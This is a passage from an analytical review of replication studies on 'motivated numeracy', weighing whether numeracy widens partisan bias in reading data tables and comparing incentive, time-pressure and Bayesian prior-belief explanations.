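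This is good evidence that the congeniality effect does not appear on every divisive subject, but we can learn little from it about amplification, because numeracy cannot enlarge an effect that does not exist. Amplification also requires numeracy to help people with the task, and here more numerate participants were no more accurate overall. Many people seem to have ignored the numbers. On a further table about symptoms, 84% answered correctly when the figures showed that a dry cough was more common in COVID-19 than in influenza, but only 9% did when the same figures showed the opposite.

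The Swedish refugee experiment meets both conditions, since it had a large congeniality effect and the more numerate participants were generally more accurate. Two British experiments on rules to cut carbon emissions also meet them, although their congeniality effects were small. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, found no significant amplification among 556 people (p = 0.073) or among 1,198 people in a preregistered follow-up (p = 0.907). The first estimate leaned towards amplification, but the second, from about twice as many people, was almost zero.

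### One result, two verdicts

The closest copy of the original design is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and four colleagues, including Västfjäll and Tinghög. It had 3,000 participants, nearly three times as many as the original. Later authors disagree about its result. Maguire and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the replication, say it failed to find evidence for the pattern, and Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also list it among the studies that did not find the effect. Stagnaro and colleagues list its result as mixed.

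Kahan and colleagues had tested amplification once, in a single model of all four tables. Persson's team fitted a separate model to each table and tested each for an interaction between numeracy and political outlook. With separate models, amplification makes two predictions, one for each gun-control table.

When a study tests two predictions, the results may support only one. Yu and Opfer report that Persson's team found no "general" interaction, and elsewhere they call the findings inconsistent. Readers who think the theory requires the pattern on both tables will see a failure, while those looking for any trace of it will prefer "mixed". The stricter reading seems fairer to a preregistered test, because fitting separate models gives more than one chance of a significant result and each model uses only part of the data.

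Yu and Opfer repeated this analysis on their own data from 1,000 Americans recruited in 2021 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They found a significant interaction on only one of the two gun-control tables and concluded that there was no consistent effect. The direction of the significant result matters more than they say. They scored conservatism as positive, so amplification predicts an odds ratio above one on the table where the ban increased crime. They found 0.69, which means that numeracy helped conservatives *less* than liberals on the table whose answer suited conservatives. Anyone who counted significant interactions without checking their direction would have treated a result that contradicts the theory as partial support for it.

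Yu and Opfer's preregistered test, which combined all the tables in one model, was not significant (p = 0.234), and the estimate for the two gun-control tables was again in the opposite direction from amplification. When they replaced political outlook with participants' prior beliefs about gun control, they did find an interaction with numeracy. This analysis was unplanned, and it concerns a separate question, the source of the bias.

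Yu and Opfer's study adds to the list of failures, but it should not count for much. More numerate people did better than others when the correct answer was "increase" but worse when it was "decrease", in both the skin cream and gun control problems. It is hard to see how skill with numbers could make someone worse at reading half of the tables. More likely, some participants clicked on the first answer without reading carefully. In the gun problem, at least, the statement about a decrease came first, so careless people would have been right whenever "decrease" was correct, and they would probably have scored badly on the numeracy test too. Participants' party and ideology also correlated at only 0.50, which is low for politically divided Americans. Half of the participants saw the figures as lines instead of a table, and Yu and Opfer registered their plan after they had collected and analyzed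 data from 429 people.

### An interaction in someone else's data

Guay and Johnston (2022) provide the best independent support for amplification since Nurse and Grant, though their aim was to test whether conservatives are more prone to motivated reasoning than liberals. They found little evidence of such a difference. Their first experiment used the same four numbers as Kahan's, on topics that included abortion, gun control, immigration and the minimum wage. They defined each participant's side in three ways, by position on the issue, by ideology and by party.

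Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, rechecked the analysis for the Institute for Replication, an organization that re-examines published research. They collected no new data, but ran the original code, varied the assumptions and found the results robust. The congeniality effect was clear under all three definitions, with log odds of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.48. Where about half of people answer correctly, these are equivalent to roughly 12 to 15 percentage points.

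They looked at numeracy because they worried that one side might be better at arithmetic, which could distort the comparison of liberals with conservatives. It was not: Democrats got 43% of seven short questions right and Republicans 44%. In the course of this check they also printed the interactions between numeracy and the experimental treatment:

| How the side was defined | Interaction with numeracy | Standard error | p |
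|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the issue | 0.049 | 0.116 | 0.68 |
| Ideology | 0.312 | 0.144 | 0.03 |
| Party | 0.344 | 0.131 | 0.009 |

Briggs and colleagues printed these figures to show that scoring the numeracy test differently would make little difference, and they drew no conclusion about amplification. They do not state how they coded the treatment in these models. In their other tables, a positive congeniality coefficient means people were more accurate on congenial evidence. If the same coding applies here, the positive interactions mean this accuracy gap widened with numeracy.

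On that reading, the result deserves more attention than it has had. The party result would remain significant after a standard correction for running three tests, though the ideology result would not. The pattern also fits Kahan's theory in one respect, because identity-protective cognition is about loyalty to a group, and party measures that better than an opinion on the minimum wage does. But the test that defined groups by issue position had the most participants (about 1,435, against 956 for ideology and 1,198 for party) and showed almost no amplification. The three tests also share participants, so they are not independent evidence. Nobody had planned them as tests of amplification, so it is hard to know how many similar results in other datasets have gone unreported because they showed no effect.

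### A sample that met the objection

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to answer the complaint about samples. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel whose members the research organization NORC selects at random from a national sampling frame. They consulted one of the original authors and confirmed that the panel was representative enough to meet the earlier criticism. Their sample was probably more representative than the original YouGov sample, because YouGov matches volunteers to the population. They also preregistered the study. All 2,355 participants read a political table, compared with about 555 in the original.

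In January 2022, each participant answered a question about one table. Its subject was gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes, all of which had divided Democrats and Republicans in earlier testing. Participants first gave their position on the subject and took a nine-question numeracy test. They then read about cities that had or had not adopted a policy. The table used Kahan's four numbers, and the study randomized the order of the labels.

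People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics (interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate people were also more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount on congenial and uncongenial tables (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). The interaction between numeracy and congeniality was 0.002 (p = 0.94). This finding held whether the model was linear or allowed a curve, and whether it used percentages or odds. The researchers also found no sign that numeracy amplified the effect of congeniality when they analyzed liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans separately.

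Several of the intervals in the article do not fit the estimates next to them. For example, the overall benefit of numeracy appears as 0.111 with an interval from 0.035 to 0.077. A mixture of units would explain this. Right-or-wrong answers have a standard deviation of about one half, so a standardized coefficient of 0.111 means about 5.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of numeracy, the middle of the printed interval. The intervals for congenial and uncongenial tables, which run from about 0.10 to just over 0.30, fit a third unit, the gain from zero to nine correct answers on the numeracy test.

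The interval for the interaction runs from −0.04 to 0.0043. The upper end is probably a typo for 0.043, which would put the estimate in the middle of the interval and make the interval about as wide as expected for 2,355 people. These corrections are inferred from the arithmetic, but they are consistent with each other, and none changes the conclusion.

The figures also allow a rough comparison with the original study. They imply that one standard deviation of numeracy was about 2.5 questions, so the step Kahan and colleagues used, from three correct answers to seven, is about 1.6 standard deviations. Over that step, the gap in the new study changed by less than half a point, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Kahan and colleagues reported that the gap grew by 20 points, with a margin of 16.

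The original 20-point figure is for fairly typical partisans, whereas the new figure averages over strong and weak partisans. Averaged the same way, the original figure would be about 16 points, with a margin of 13. That estimate is still well outside the range of the new result, although the lower end of the original's range is inside it. A study as precise as Stagnaro's would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size, and would have detected one half as large about two times in three. Averaging the two studies, weighted by precision, gives growth of about 4 points, with a margin of 6. A small amount of amplification remains possible, but the new data make it very hard to believe that the gap nearly doubles among numerate people.

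The result for gun control, the original subject, is even less favourable to the theory. Among people below the median in numeracy, those given a congenial table did 19 points better than those given an uncongenial one (p = 0.001). Above the median, the difference was 2 points (p = 0.81). The gap shrank with numeracy, as the science comprehension thesis predicts, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.089). Only about 470 people read a gun-control table, so this is weak evidence that the gap shrinks. It is better evidence against the idea that amplification occurs only for guns. Taxation was the only subject where the gap grew with numeracy, and that interaction was not significant either (p = 0.069).

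The congeniality effect itself was also much smaller than in 2013. Even after an adjustment for weaker partisans, Kahan's average participant would have shown a gap of about 20 points, and Stagnaro's figure is less than half that. Part of the difference may come from the subjects, since the effect evidently varies between them.

A defender of the original result could attribute the failed replication to the years between the two experiments or to the order of the questions. A numeracy test just before the table might prompt people to calculate, and numerate people might then work out answers they would otherwise have accepted at a glance. But an effect that disappears after a few word problems would be much less important than the one that made motivated numeracy famous. Defenders can no longer blame sample quality, because the replication used a larger and more representative sample than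 the original.

### The studies side by side

The table below lists these studies and the experiment by Connor and colleagues on migration. Stagnaro and colleagues also count *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* as a failure, along with a study by Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina on whether incentives change the effect. Counting successes and failures would be a poor way to judge the effect, because the tests differ so much in size and quality. Yu and Opfer call for a formal meta-analysis, which would weight each study by its precision. It would also need to record the direction of every interaction, since a result labelled only "significant" or "mixed" may run against the theory.

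| Study | Participants | Subject | Congeniality effect | Did numeracy widen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans, half on gun control | Gun control | 25 points at low numeracy, 45 at high | Yes, by 20 points (±16) |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 American students | Three political issues | Yes | No (p = 0.944) |
| Nurse and Grant | Australians | Climate change | Yes | Yes |
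| Connor and colleagues | Western Europeans | Migration | Yes | No |
| Linköping group, first experiment | 1,015 Swedes | Refugees and crime | 19 and 20 points | No; it narrowed on one table (p = 0.066) and was flat on the other (p = 0.852) |
| Linköping group, later experiment | 1,211 Swedes | Refugees; gender quotas | Yes | Narrower on refugees, wider on quotas |
| *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* | 3,000 people | Gun control | Not consistently related to numeracy | No general interaction |
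| Maguire and colleagues | 880 Americans in the combined test | COVID-19 | None | No |
| Guay and Johnston, rechecked by Briggs and colleagues | 956 to 1,435 Americans | Several issues | About 12 to 15 points | Apparently yes by party (p = 0.009) and ideology (p = 0.03); no by issue position (p = 0.68) |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five issues | 9 points | No (p = 0.94) |
| Hutmacher and colleagues | 556 and 1,198 people in Britain | Carbon emissions | Small (correlations of 0.09 and 0.11) | No (p = 0.073 and p = 0.907) |
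| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 Americans, half on gun control | Gun control | Yes | No (p = 0.234) |

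## What makes the bias in reading data larger or smaller

The congeniality effect in the replications ranged from zero on COVID-19 tables to more than 30 points among Swedes with strong feelings about national identity. Those studies differed in too many ways for a comparison to show why. Other researchers have changed one feature of the table task at a time, such as how hard the sums are, whether a correct answer earns money or how long people have to think.

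If politics affects only guesses, as in the simple model of solving and guessing, the gap should shrink whenever more people can solve the problem. If Kahan and colleagues are right about selective checking, it should also shrink when people have a good reason to be careful.

### Easier tables

Baker and colleagues varied the difficulty of the tables in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (2020). They gave each of 1,202 Americans from Mechanical Turk six tables at one of three levels of difficulty. The correct answers suited liberals on two tables and conservatives on another two, and the other two tables were about skin cream and a migraine drug. The easy and intermediate tables had row and column totals and convenient numbers such as 100 and 50. The difficult ones had no totals and used numbers such as 116 and 92.

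Baker and colleagues found that people were more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics. This bias did not change significantly with numeracy (p > 0.20) or difficulty (p > 0.79), although each step up in difficulty cut the odds of a correct answer by more than a third.

The result for difficulty is imprecise. The congeniality effect was 0.13 log odds for each point on a seven-point political scale, and the margin of error for its change between easy and difficult tables was about ±0.2. The effect could therefore have been close to zero on the easy tables without the researchers detecting the difference.

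The experiment also had a mistake in its numbers. In the original task, the two common shortcuts, comparing across the top row and comparing down the first column, both give the wrong answer. In this experiment, the first shortcut gave the right answer on every table, and the second did so on five of the six easy tables, three of the intermediate ones and two of the difficult ones. The experiment was therefore not a fair test of Kahan's theory, which depends on the first impression being misleading.

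The mistake is also informative about selective checking. If the first impression is correct, someone who distrusts it and does the calculation will only confirm it, so selective checking should produce little or no gap, at least among numerate people. Yet a gap appeared. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may have made little effort and guessed from their beliefs, knowingly given a wrong answer, or used the shortcuts less than earlier research implied. They doubt the first explanation because participants spent an average of about a minute on each table, though some may have answered almost at once.

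### Doing the sums for the reader

Even when the numbers are easy to work with, people still have to work out that they need to compare proportions. Yu and Opfer removed that step for half of their participants by replacing the table with two number lines of equal length, one for each group of cities. Green showed the share of cities where crime fell and red the share where it rose, so participants could compare the green parts by eye.

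Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table. The abstract describes this as "75 percent greater accuracy", but 75% is the increase in the odds of a correct answer. Even 56% is poor for a problem that people can solve by looking at the lines, and it fits the other signs of careless answering in this sample.

The lines improved accuracy, but their effect on bias remains uncertain. Yu and Opfer concluded that the lines did not reduce bias. They had planned to test whether the lines helped more with gun control than with skin cream, but equal help on both topics could still close the gap between congenial and uncongenial answers. Their full regression model measures the congeniality effect more directly, as an odds ratio in which 1 would mean no effect. The ratio was 2.28 with tables and works out at about 1.62 with lines, a reduction of about 40% in log odds that was not significant.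 When they defined sides by prior belief about gun control instead, the gap was slightly wider with lines, again not significantly.

Printing the percentages has given a clearer result. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in Britain with about 1,000 people each. The political table showed whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. Participants first answered from the raw numbers and later saw the same table again with help. The help was a paragraph that worked through the calculation in the first experiment and a percentage next to each number in the second.

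The researchers assigned people to sides using a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures support for strict authority and traditional morals. They analyzed only people who scored well above or below average, about a third of each sample. The next table shows how many points more accurate these people were when the answer suited their outlook. The gaps after the worked calculation come from subtracting the first-attempt results from the published averages of both attempts.

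| Help and reader | Gap without help | Gap with help |
|---|---|---|
| Worked calculation, high authoritarianism | 23 points | 9 points |
| Worked calculation, low authoritarianism | 18 points | 14 points |
| Percentages in the table, high authoritarianism | 33 points | 2 points |
| Percentages in the table, low authoritarianism | 19 points | 13 points |

The percentages nearly eliminated the gap among highly authoritarian readers. Their accuracy stayed at 64% when the answer was congenial and doubled from 31% to 62% when it was uncongenial. Evidently, many people who had misread a table with an uncongenial answer were willing to report that answer once they could see it.

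Averaged over the two groups of readers, the worked calculation reduced the bias from a gap of 21 points to 11, and the percentages reduced it from 26 to 8. Gustafsson and colleagues call the first reduction slight and the second substantial, and say that people probably did not read the calculation. But only about 40 people from each group read each version of the table, so chance could easily explain the difference between the two reductions. The worked calculation also stated the percentages, so the two experiments gave readers much the same help, in different places.

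Neither experiment had a group that answered twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. But people who wanted to seem consistent may have repeated their first answer, which would hide part of the help's benefit.

The table could still mislead with percentages. Extremism had risen in 75% of the towns with relaxed rules and fallen in 25%, so someone who read only the top row would still think that relaxing the rules had increased it. The other shortcut, comparing down a column, had also been misleading but now gave the right answer (75% against 84%). This may be why percentages helped when rounder numbers had not.

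Gustafsson and colleagues describe a study by Dieckmann and others that supports the same conclusion with a different kind of evidence. People read that a gun law would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults and judged which values in that range were most likely. They tended to favour the end that suited their views on guns. This bias was much smaller, but still present, when a graphic showed that the middle values were most likely.

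### Paying for correct answers

Paying people for correct answers should directly strengthen their motivation to be accurate. Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, cite two studies of political knowledge in which rewards or appeals for accuracy cut partisan bias by as much as half. The participants were given no new information, so some of them must have known or suspected the right answer and chosen a partisan one anyway.

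In the usual table task, someone may work out that the data show a gun ban reduced crime but choose the other statement to signal that they don't believe it. Khanna and Sood call this motivated responding, and distinguish it from motivated learning, in which people misread the evidence itself. The task cannot separate the two.

One study tested whether the bias arises when people read data or when they report what the data showed. It showed people a table, took it away and only then offered some of them a small payment for reporting the result accurately. The offer came too late to affect how they read the numbers, but it still reduced the congeniality effect. Part of the effect must therefore arise when people answer, either because they misreport what they learned or because they guess in their own side's favour. Participants also showed little bias when they recalled the numbers.

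Payment may have moved some of the bias from how people read the data to how credible they found the study. People generally rated a study as more credible when its result was congenial, by 0.42 points with payment and 0.08 without. Khanna and Sood compare this to whack-a-mole, because bias that disappears in one place comes up in another. But the 0.34-point increase is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance.

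For *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) gave 3,050 Americans a table about mask mandates and COVID-19 cases in May 2021, and offered two-thirds of them $1 for a correct answer. They announced the payment before people saw the table, so that it could affect how people read the table as well as how they answered. The accuracies below are predicted by their regression model. "Less numerate" means about one correct answer out of six, and "more numerate" means just over four. The neutral column is for political moderates.

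| Reader | Uncongenial | Neutral | Congenial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate, unpaid | 41% | 43% | 45% | 4 points |
| Less numerate, paid | 40% | 40% | 39% | −1 point |
| More numerate, unpaid | 34% | 41% | 49% | 15 points |
| More numerate, paid | 40% | 45% | 49% | 9 points |

Payment changed overall accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but it may have made people less biased. The gap fell by 5 or 6 points at both levels of numeracy. At average numeracy, the estimated congeniality effect was about three-quarters smaller with payment, though this reduction was not significant (p of about 0.11). The experiment therefore does not contradict the reduction that Khanna and Sood found, although summaries that say incentives had no effect often obscure this.

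A dollar may be too little to make people try harder. Trying harder may also not help someone who has not realized that reading the table requires comparing proportions. Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?*, found no effect of payment in five experiments where people had to discover the rule behind a set of categories.

Chung's experiment is better evidence for amplification than Stagnaro and colleagues suggest by counting it as a failure to replicate. In the planned test, among unpaid people, the gap was 12 points wider for the more numerate, which was not significant (p = 0.073). It was also 10 points wider for the more numerate in the larger paid group (p = 0.023). Combining the groups gives a difference of about 11 points, with a margin of error of about 7.

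Attention could also explain this result. Some people who got only one numeracy question right were probably not reading carefully, and people who answer at random show no gap. Chung and colleagues removed participants who failed a check on what they had read, but such checks miss some inattentive people. Without payment, more numerate people were no more accurate on the table overall, which fits Kahan and colleagues' explanation poorly.

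The order of the questions mattered too. Chung and colleagues gave some participants the numeracy test before the table and others the test after it, and found the congeniality effect only when the test came after. Answering word problems may put people in a calculating frame of mind. But Stagnaro and colleagues always gave the numeracy test first and still found a 9-point gap, so taking the test first does not reliably remove the bias.

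### Less time, or more encouragement to think

Hurrying people should increase political bias if the bias comes from fast, intuitive thinking, but reduce it if the bias comes from selective checking, because they have less time to check. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021), Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues tested these predictions on 1,207 Swedes, who read tables about refugees and crime, gender quotas and company profits, and a skin lotion. Half had 45 seconds for each table and the rest had no limit. The typical response took 32 seconds with the time limit and 56 without it.

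The time limit reduced accuracy by about 18 points on the refugee table and 7 on the quota table. The estimated political gap was about a quarter smaller on refugees and half as large on quotas, though neither change was significant at the 5% level. Strömbäck and colleagues conclude that time pressure did not affect motivated reasoning. Their estimates are also compatible with a modest reduction, as the checking explanation predicts, but do not support the idea that people are more partisan when they hurry.

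Connor and colleagues had 746 participants spend ten minutes researching either medical treatments or immigration policy, depending on which table they would see afterward. Some used rbutr, a website that links articles to rebuttals, and the rest searched however they liked. The two groups were about equally accurate in reading the tables (p = 0.53).

This result provides little evidence about whether encouraging people to think reduces bias, because everyone had to do some research and there was no group without encouragement to compare them with. The rbutr site also malfunctioned for an unknown number of people, and the researchers could afford fewer than half of the 1,600 participants they had planned. Overall accuracy was 43%, close to the original experiment's 41%, so the research probably did not help much. Participants also did this research before they saw the table, and it was about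 the general subject. Connor and colleagues point to an earlier study of another reasoning error, in which numerate people did better when they had to give reasons for each possible answer while working on the question. Participants in their own experiment did not have to do this with the table.

### Traits of the reader

In the prayer-room experiments, highly authoritarian readers at first had wider gaps than readers low in authoritarianism (23 points against 18 in the first experiment, and 33 against 19 in the second). This does not show that they were more biased, because one version of the table may have been easier for everyone, as with the two gun-control tables. In the second experiment, a 7-point difference in difficulty would explain the entire contrast between the two groups.

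Numeracy made a clearer difference, though it did not widen the gap between congenial and uncongenial answers; its effect on that gap in the first experiment was not significant. The most numerate people in that experiment answered correctly 89% of the time on skin cream but only 68% on prayer rooms. The least numerate did slightly better on prayer rooms (47%) than on skin cream (41%). As Gustafsson and colleagues predicted, the numerate lost accuracy again in the second experiment, falling from 85% to 75%.

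The original gun-control experiment has the same pattern if we average its congenial and uncongenial results. Highly numerate people's accuracy falls from about 64% on skin cream to 56% on guns, while less numerate people's rises from 31% to about 40%. A simple explanation is that some people on each side answer by their politics when the topic is political. Across the two versions of a table, that approach is right half the time, which is worse than calculating but better than a shortcut that is almost always wrong. A political topic can therefore reduce numerate people's accuracy more than other people's without making numerate people any more partisan.

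### Whether the topic changes what numeracy does

The time-pressure experiment is the later Linköping study, in which numeracy seemed to have opposite effects on the two topics. Strömbäck and colleagues concluded that the role of analytical thinking depends on the topic, but their regression table supports this only weakly. The two interactions are 0.008 and −0.007, each with a standard error of 0.005, and neither is significant even at the 10% level. The difference between them is about twice its standard error, which is some evidence that the topics differ. But the researchers could only speculate about the reason, and they used a single version of each data table, so the difference may not come from the topic.

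If the topic were responsible, the same topic should give similar results in different studies. So far it has not:

- **Guns.** Numeracy widened the gap in the original experiment, but the gap was narrower among numerate people when Stagnaro and colleagues repeated the topic.
- **Refugees.** The later Linköping experiment used only a table showing a decrease in crime, for which the first had found that numeracy made almost no difference to the gap.
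- **Masks.** Chung and colleagues found a congeniality effect that was larger among numerate people. Seven months earlier, Maguire and colleagues had found no congeniality effect on masks at all.

Payment's effects on each party are just as inconsistent. According to Chung and colleagues, payment in Khanna and Sood's study reduced bias among opponents of concealed carry, who are mostly liberal, but not among supporters. In Chung and colleagues' own unplanned analysis, payment reduced bias by 24 to 30 points among conservatives and increased it by 15 points among numerate liberals. Reductions that large are suspicious because the overall gap was only about 10 points.

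Small groups can also produce large gaps where politics should not matter. In Gustafsson's first experiment, highly authoritarian people were right 68% of the time when the skin cream helped and 36% when it made the rash worse. That 32-point gap was twice their average gap on prayer rooms, but in the second experiment the skin cream gap was 4 points.

These reversals look more like noise from many small tests than a pattern. Topics could still differ, but showing that they do would take far larger samples. With the original design and no skin-cream tables, a researcher would need about 11,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in amplification between two topics. That is four times as many as the researcher would need to detect 10 points of amplification on one topic.

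## Loyalty to a group or trust in what one already believed

The table experiments are open to the objection Kunda recorded, because opposing partisans differ in their prior beliefs about gun bans as well as in their loyalties. Random assignment does not solve this, since researchers can randomly assign the table but not the reader's politics. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the standard experimental designs often undermine the conclusion that political motives cause the bias. Swapping the column headings to make a result unwelcome also makes it implausible to most partisans.

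### Disagreement without a motive

Suppose Anna and Ben both correctly read the table in which a gun ban decreased crime. They agree that there is an even chance that the study is sound, in which case it gives the right answer, and an even chance that it is worthless, in which case it is equally likely to report an increase or a decrease. The chance of a reported decrease is then 75% if bans reduce crime and 25% if they increase it, a ratio of three to one.

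Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio here is 3, so the evidence triples each person's odds that bans reduce crime. Anna began undecided, at odds of 1:1, and ends at 3:1, or 75%. Ben began at 1:9, or 10%, and ends at 3:9, or 25%. Anna now believes that bans reduce crime, and Ben still believes that they do not. Both moved towards the evidence, yet their disagreement grew from 40 percentage points to 50.

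Ben and Anna also come to disagree about the quality of the study. Ben thought that a sound study had only a 10% chance of reporting a decrease and a worthless one a 50% chance, so the reported decrease makes him suspect that the study is worthless. Anna thought both kinds of study were equally likely to report a decrease, so she learns nothing about which kind she is reading. The next table adds Carla, who began 90% sure that bans reduce crime.

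| Reader | Bans reduce crime: before | Bans reduce crime: after | Study is sound: before | Study is sound: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10% | 25% | 50% | 17% |
| Anna | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Carla | 90% | 96% | 50% | 64% |

If an experimenter asked these three people to rate the study, those whose views it matched more closely would trust it more. That would look like motivated reasoning, but none of them wants bans to work or to fail.

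Prior beliefs could also make the gap between opposing partisans widen with numeracy, even if nobody was protecting an identity. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that numerate people may be better informed, or at least think they are, and so believe they have strong grounds for their views. They might then suspect the source of any evidence that contradicts them. But prior beliefs could also make the gap shrink with numeracy, because people who cannot interpret a table may fall back on what they already thought. Whether the gap grows or shrinks therefore does not by itself show whether group loyalty causes it.

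### Answering a different question

Participants in the table task are supposed to say what a study's results show, but some may instead answer the more interesting question of whether gun bans reduce crime. Ben read the table correctly and raised his estimate of the chance that bans reduce crime, but only to 25%. If he answers whether bans reduce crime, the experimenter will count his answer as a misreading of the table.

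Ben's answer is sincere, unlike the motivated responding that Khanna and Sood describe. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because paying people to report a table's result accurately gives them a reason to be candid and also clarifies which question they should answer. Either effect could explain why payment reduced the bias in Khanna and Sood's experiment.

People can also rate evidence poorly and still change their beliefs in response to it. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a 1987 experiment by Kunda in which people read research linking heavy coffee drinking among women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research more negatively than other participants did, yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own chance of getting the disease. Someone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that these women had resisted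 the research's conclusion.

### Rating a test of open-mindedness

These ambiguities affect one of the experiments that made amplification seem general. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) gave the three-question cognitive reflection test to 1,750 American adults, who then rated, on a six-point scale, whether the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded a person is.

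A control group heard only that psychologists believe the test measures these qualities. Another group also heard that, in a recent study, people who accept evidence of climate change had scored higher than those who reject it. A third group heard the reverse. The messages to the second and third groups each implied that one political side was more open-minded than the other.

| What participants heard | Average rating, left-leaning | Average rating, right-leaning |
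|---|---|---|
| Nothing about climate change | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Climate believers score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Climate sceptics score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Liberals and conservatives were both more likely to call the test valid when they heard that their own side scored higher, and by similar amounts. To see whether reflection strengthened this effect, Kahan compared people who had answered two of the three questions correctly with people who had answered none. Only a fifth of participants scored two or more. When participants heard that sceptics scored higher, the gap between liberals and conservatives in the chance of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points (±19) wider among those with two correct answers than among those with none. When they heard that believers scored higher, the gap was 8 points wider (±11), which could be chance.

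Taken together, the two results are stronger than that contrast suggests. Comparing the messages directly, as the gun-control experiment compares its two tables, gives an increase of about 0.33 log odds for each standard deviation of test score. If the groups were about the same size, this increase is roughly three standard errors from zero, which is better evidence for an interaction than the original table experiment provided.

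The interaction may still have little to do with motives. Kahan had not predicted the difference between the messages. He suggests that people were used to hearing sceptics called closed-minded but were surprised by the opposite charge. Because the wording was dense, less reflective participants may have misunderstood the unfamiliar message. If so, they may have been just as ready to defend their side but failed to notice that the message threatened or flattered it.

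Prior beliefs offer another explanation. Someone who thinks the evidence for climate change is overwhelming will expect open-minded people to accept it. If they hear that people who reject climate change score higher on a test of open-mindedness, they have a reason to doubt the test, just as Ben had a reason to doubt the study. Reflective people may be more likely to notice that reason.

### Holding prior beliefs constant

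Researchers can separate the influence of group loyalty from that of prior belief by measuring each one. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) did this in three studies, reported in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. They kept the usual design, in which people evaluate evidence that favours or threatens their side, but also recorded what participants already believed about the factual issue and controlled for it statistically. In effect, this compares people who hold the same factual belief but belong to opposite political groups.

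Group identity still affected how people reasoned, which supports the claim that partisans favour their own side. But cognitive sophistication tended to magnify the effect of prior beliefs, not the effect of identity. If that is right, the most sophisticated partisans could show the widest gap because they rely more on what they think they know, and the gap would not be evidence of how loyal they are. Tappin (2018) was more guarded in an earlier version of this work, in the doctoral thesis *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation*, and called the evidence on sophistication "undiagnostic".

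Even after statistical control for prior belief, the estimated effect of identity may be too large. A single survey answer about gun control cannot record everything a person has heard on the subject or how firmly they hold their view. Party affiliation is correlated with some of that missing information, so party can appear to have an effect of its own that is actually due to prior belief.

### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

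*Bayesian or biased?* instead calculates what each participant ought to believe. In its first study, 501 Americans from Mechanical Turk rated the chance that each of 16 political statements was true. Half would favour Democrats if true, and half would favour Republicans. One was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump.

After each rating, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, a signal they knew was right two times in three. Later they rated all the statements again, without a reminder of their first answer or of the signal. Someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75%, because the signal doubles the odds from 3:2 to 3:1. A second rating of 80% would be 5 points too high. Politically biased participants would move too far after welcome signals or not far enough after unwelcome ones.

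This method takes a person's starting belief as given, so differences in prior beliefs cannot be mistaken for bias. It also specifies how strong the evidence is and measures the person's final belief instead of their opinion of the evidence.

People who did better on a seven-question version of the cognitive reflection test ended up closer to the correct figure. The correlation between score and error was modest (−0.20) when Tappin and colleagues measured error in percentage points, and weaker (−0.06, p = 0.086) when they measured it as a ratio.

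The results on political bias are harder to interpret. Tappin and colleagues report little evidence that analytic thinking magnified this bias, but all four of their tests, two in each of two studies, showed a statistically significant interaction in the direction expected if it did. In the first study, participants moved about 1 point further after welcome signals and 0.8 points less after unwelcome ones for each extra correct answer on the reflection test.

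Their explanation of the first study is persuasive. The least reflective people were biased *against* their own side, moving too far after unwelcome signals and not far enough after welcome ones. The most reflective people were close to the correct figure after both. The difference between responses to welcome and unwelcome signals therefore rose with reflection, but only from below zero to about zero. A positive interaction normally suggests that bias grows with reflection, but here it shrank.

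The second study, which measured how informative participants thought the signals were, is less reassuring. Participants generally changed their beliefs too little. With each extra correct answer on the reflection test, people moved 1.5 points further after welcome signals (p < 0.001) but only 0.5 points further after unwelcome ones (p = 0.244). This resembles the original table experiment, where skill helped much more when the answer was welcome. Tappin and colleagues correctly point out that more reflective people did not fall further short after unwelcome signals, but people can also become more one-sided by improving only after welcome ones.

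The task also gave skilled people little opportunity to use their skill. Amplification is supposed to work through attacking arguments and checking misleading first impressions, and a one-word signal contains neither. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that they had to simplify the information so that they could calculate a correct response. Their experiment is a better test of whether reflective people update their beliefs sensibly than of whether they can build a better case for their own side.

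### Messages that carry no information

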